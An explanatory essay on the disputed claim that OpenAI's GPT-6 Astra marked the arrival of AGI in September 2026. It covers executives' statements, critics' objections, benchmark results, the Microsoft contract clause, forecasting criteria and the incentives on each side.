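On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). His other remarks were more careful than this apparent announcement. He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*), and added that he would "leave it up to the reader" to decide (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

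He also predicted that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to around the time of the launch, and said "I think it might be about this model" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026)). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman didn't say that it was. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

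Brockman had been even less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Although he could see all of OpenAI's internal results, he thought the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it.

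His colleagues gave other answers at around the same time. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told *Time* about a week earlier that the company hadn't quite reached AGI. He expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that OpenAI was 80% of the way there. Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but suggested it was "sort of" here.

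### What Huang said about Astra

Huang dropped the qualifications on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account had not used the term in its launch posts. Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

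Huang gave no definition, and his statements that year are hard to reconcile. If AI had achieved AGI by March, Astra couldn't have been the first system to do so in September. On 26 August, 11 days before his post, he had told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point", according to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

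### The objections

Gary Marcus, the AI critic, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus referred Huang to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and mastering a new video game within hours (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

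Forrester, a research company, thinks Marcus moved the goalposts. It argues that he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at a well-educated adult, and that few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-winning screenplay. The point about the screenplay is fair, but Marcus didn't invent a harder test to exclude Astra. He and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, before *A Definition of AGI* and long before Astra.

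Other critics disagreed about whether anyone could judge the claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, didn't believe that Astra was AGI either, but her reason was that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. On her view, neither the failures Walsh predicted nor any successes could settle whether Brockman was right.

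Astra almost entirely solved ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games using OpenAI's own harness, but ARC Prize wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When ARC Prize launched the games, it had warned that solving them would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize did call Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, and it is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended invention and self-improvement.

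### Evidence about a different model

The AGI Society published the most systematic response on 10 September. The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he was, the phrase doesn't specify which humans the AI must be smarter than, or at which tasks.

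The Society then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over decades. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. For some of the older tests, including Turing's imitation game, the Society cited evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had no direct test results for other proposed abilities.

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society points out that the proof is relevant to what OpenAI can build but doesn't show that Astra could have found it. If one model's results counted as another's, a company with several strong models could credit the best result from each to a single general AI that doesn't exist.

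The same caution applies to evidence against Astra. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience with GPT-5.6 is weak evidence about Astra.

The Navier–Stokes proof also makes it harder to say which general AI came first. If Astra was general, OpenAI may already have had a better general model that nobody outside the company could use. Astra would then have been the first general AI the public could use, though OpenAI may have built another one earlier.

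### Developments since September

Competitors soon came close to Astra's best-known result. On 13 October, 40 days after Astra's launch, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with 97.72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. If a score above 97% makes a model a general AI, three companies had one within ten weeks of Astra's launch. People who accept Brockman's claim on those grounds should also accept that several projects reached general AI at nearly the same time.

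The investor Nathan Benaich evidently didn't think AGI had arrived. His annual *State of AI Report*, published on 8 October, ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". In Epoch AI's November trial, Astra's successor fell short of the standard for Epoch's own employees, which also counts against the September claims.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement described what would happen to Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu explains that the clause was meant to safeguard OpenAI's mission by letting Microsoft profit from the technology only until AGI, which would be too important for one company to own. The companies changed the terms several times.

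| Date | Terms | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft loses its rights to later technology once OpenAI achieves AGI | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | Exclusive rights also end once OpenAI's systems can earn a set profit, reportedly about $100 billion | A financial target |
| October 2025 | Independent experts must confirm any declaration of AGI | An expert panel |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, with or without AGI | The calendar |

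The original clause let OpenAI's board, an interested party, declare AGI on its own and withdraw Microsoft's rights, as natlikethat explains in *Why there is no AGI*. According to Huxiu, the contract didn't define AGI. The expert panel would have been the closest thing yet to an official judge of general AI, but it never had to decide what AGI meant because OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force.

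Even a successful panel could only have judged OpenAI's systems. The contract had no procedure for recognizing general AI if Anthropic or Google built it first.

In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged. They removed both on 27 April, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era a little over four months later. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from this sequence, since companies have many reasons to revise a contract. But the change did make such remarks less consequential. Six months earlier, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute Brockman's claim, and experts would have had to examine any formal declaration.

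### Questions that need a date

Forecasting sites also need a way to decide when general AI has arrived, because they have to score their forecasters. The main question on Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send it text, images and audio and try to catch it out;
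2. assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment;
3. average at least 90% on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, with at least 75% in every subject;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, at the first attempt.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe its progress on the car, so four separate programs bundled together can't qualify. A secret system can't qualify either, because the question requires a public announcement.

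By July 2026, Metaculus had not recognised any system as the first AGI, and its forecasters were still estimating who would build it. Astra's launch would not have changed that, because OpenAI's evidence covered office work, software and science but did not include a robot building a model car, which Metaculus requires.

The answer to such a question is the date when the last requirement is met. If a system met the other three conditions in 2026 and a robot finished the car in 2029, the official answer would be 2029, although that date would mostly reflect progress in robotics.

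An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, doesn't require a robot, but it shows how criteria can go out of date. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. It must also score well on the mathematics section of the SAT after training on fewer than ten of those exams. Modern models are trained on so much of the internet that outsiders can't check how many exams they have seen. Forecasters could therefore disagree about whether a system had met the conditions even if it had all the necessary abilities.

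Other forecasts depend just as heavily on their wording. Lee asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) whether anyone will be able to grade Benaich's prediction, and contrasts it with two others:

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Benaich | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project | AI that can replace people at coding in an AI company | 2028 |
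| LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

Benaich grades his own predictions each year. He judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check. The LEAP definition is much clearer, but its panel answered in April and May, before Astra came out, so some members may since have changed their minds.

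### Who gains from saying yes or no

Nearly everyone who has declared that AGI exists could profit if others believe it. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and has invested nearly $50 billion in total in leading AI developers. In his post, Huang also mentioned 400,000 more Nvidia chips for OpenAI. Crusoe, which built the "birthplace of AGI", was raising about $3 billion at the time. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and Brockman co-founded OpenAI.

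Those who deny it have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that making models bigger would not produce AGI. He is a best-selling author well known for challenging the industry, so conceding would damage his reputation as well as lose him the bet. ARC Prize designs tests to measure the gap between AI and AGI, and would have less to do if the gap closed. While the clause was in force, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI reached AGI.

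These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the claims false. A statement against the speaker's interest would be more persuasive. Altman's comment that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI looks like one, but he also promised it by the end of the year, which gave investors a reason for optimism.

### Could people agree later?

Brockman may be right that the answer will be clearer in a few years. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" and compares it to the first smartphone, which began an era although it lacked many features of later phones. But several earlier systems could also fit that comparison.

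Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would choose the earliest. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He argues that learning to predict text gave the first large language models an open-ended range of abilities, many of which nobody had trained into them. He and Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay. That year, Microsoft researchers made the weaker claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

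| Candidate | Date | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The first large language models | Before 2023 | Agüera y Arcas |
| GPT-4, as an early sign | 2023 | Microsoft researchers |
| o3 | April 2025 | Cowen |
| Agents that carry out long tasks | Early 2026 | Sequoia Capital |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Huang, and tentatively Brockman |
| An internal OpenAI model | By the end of 2026 | Altman, as a forecast |

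Some researchers would reject every system listed so far. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that claims that general AI has arrived confuse high scores with real-world flexibility. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less text than people read.

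Hindsight could move the date in either direction. Historians often look for an invention's earliest recognisable form, which would favour the first language models. But better systems make older ones look worse. Brockman recalled that once OpenAI's staff had GPT-4, they noticed only the flaws in GPT-3.5 and couldn't imagine anyone wanting to use it, yet the public loved ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. If that keeps happening, each new generation will make the previous candidate look narrow, and the agreed date will keep moving later.

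A sudden economic change would give people firmer evidence to agree on. Halperin suggests watching real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about a point, so if investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would rise to around 10%. They had already risen three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to that rise. A study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields had fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases.

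Investors could be wrong, and general AI might take years to affect growth. Interest rates would show only when people began to expect an economic boom, which could be long before or after any particular model became general. Historians might therefore agree on when AI changed the economy and still disagree about whether the first general AI was o3, Astra or a model that OpenAI never released.
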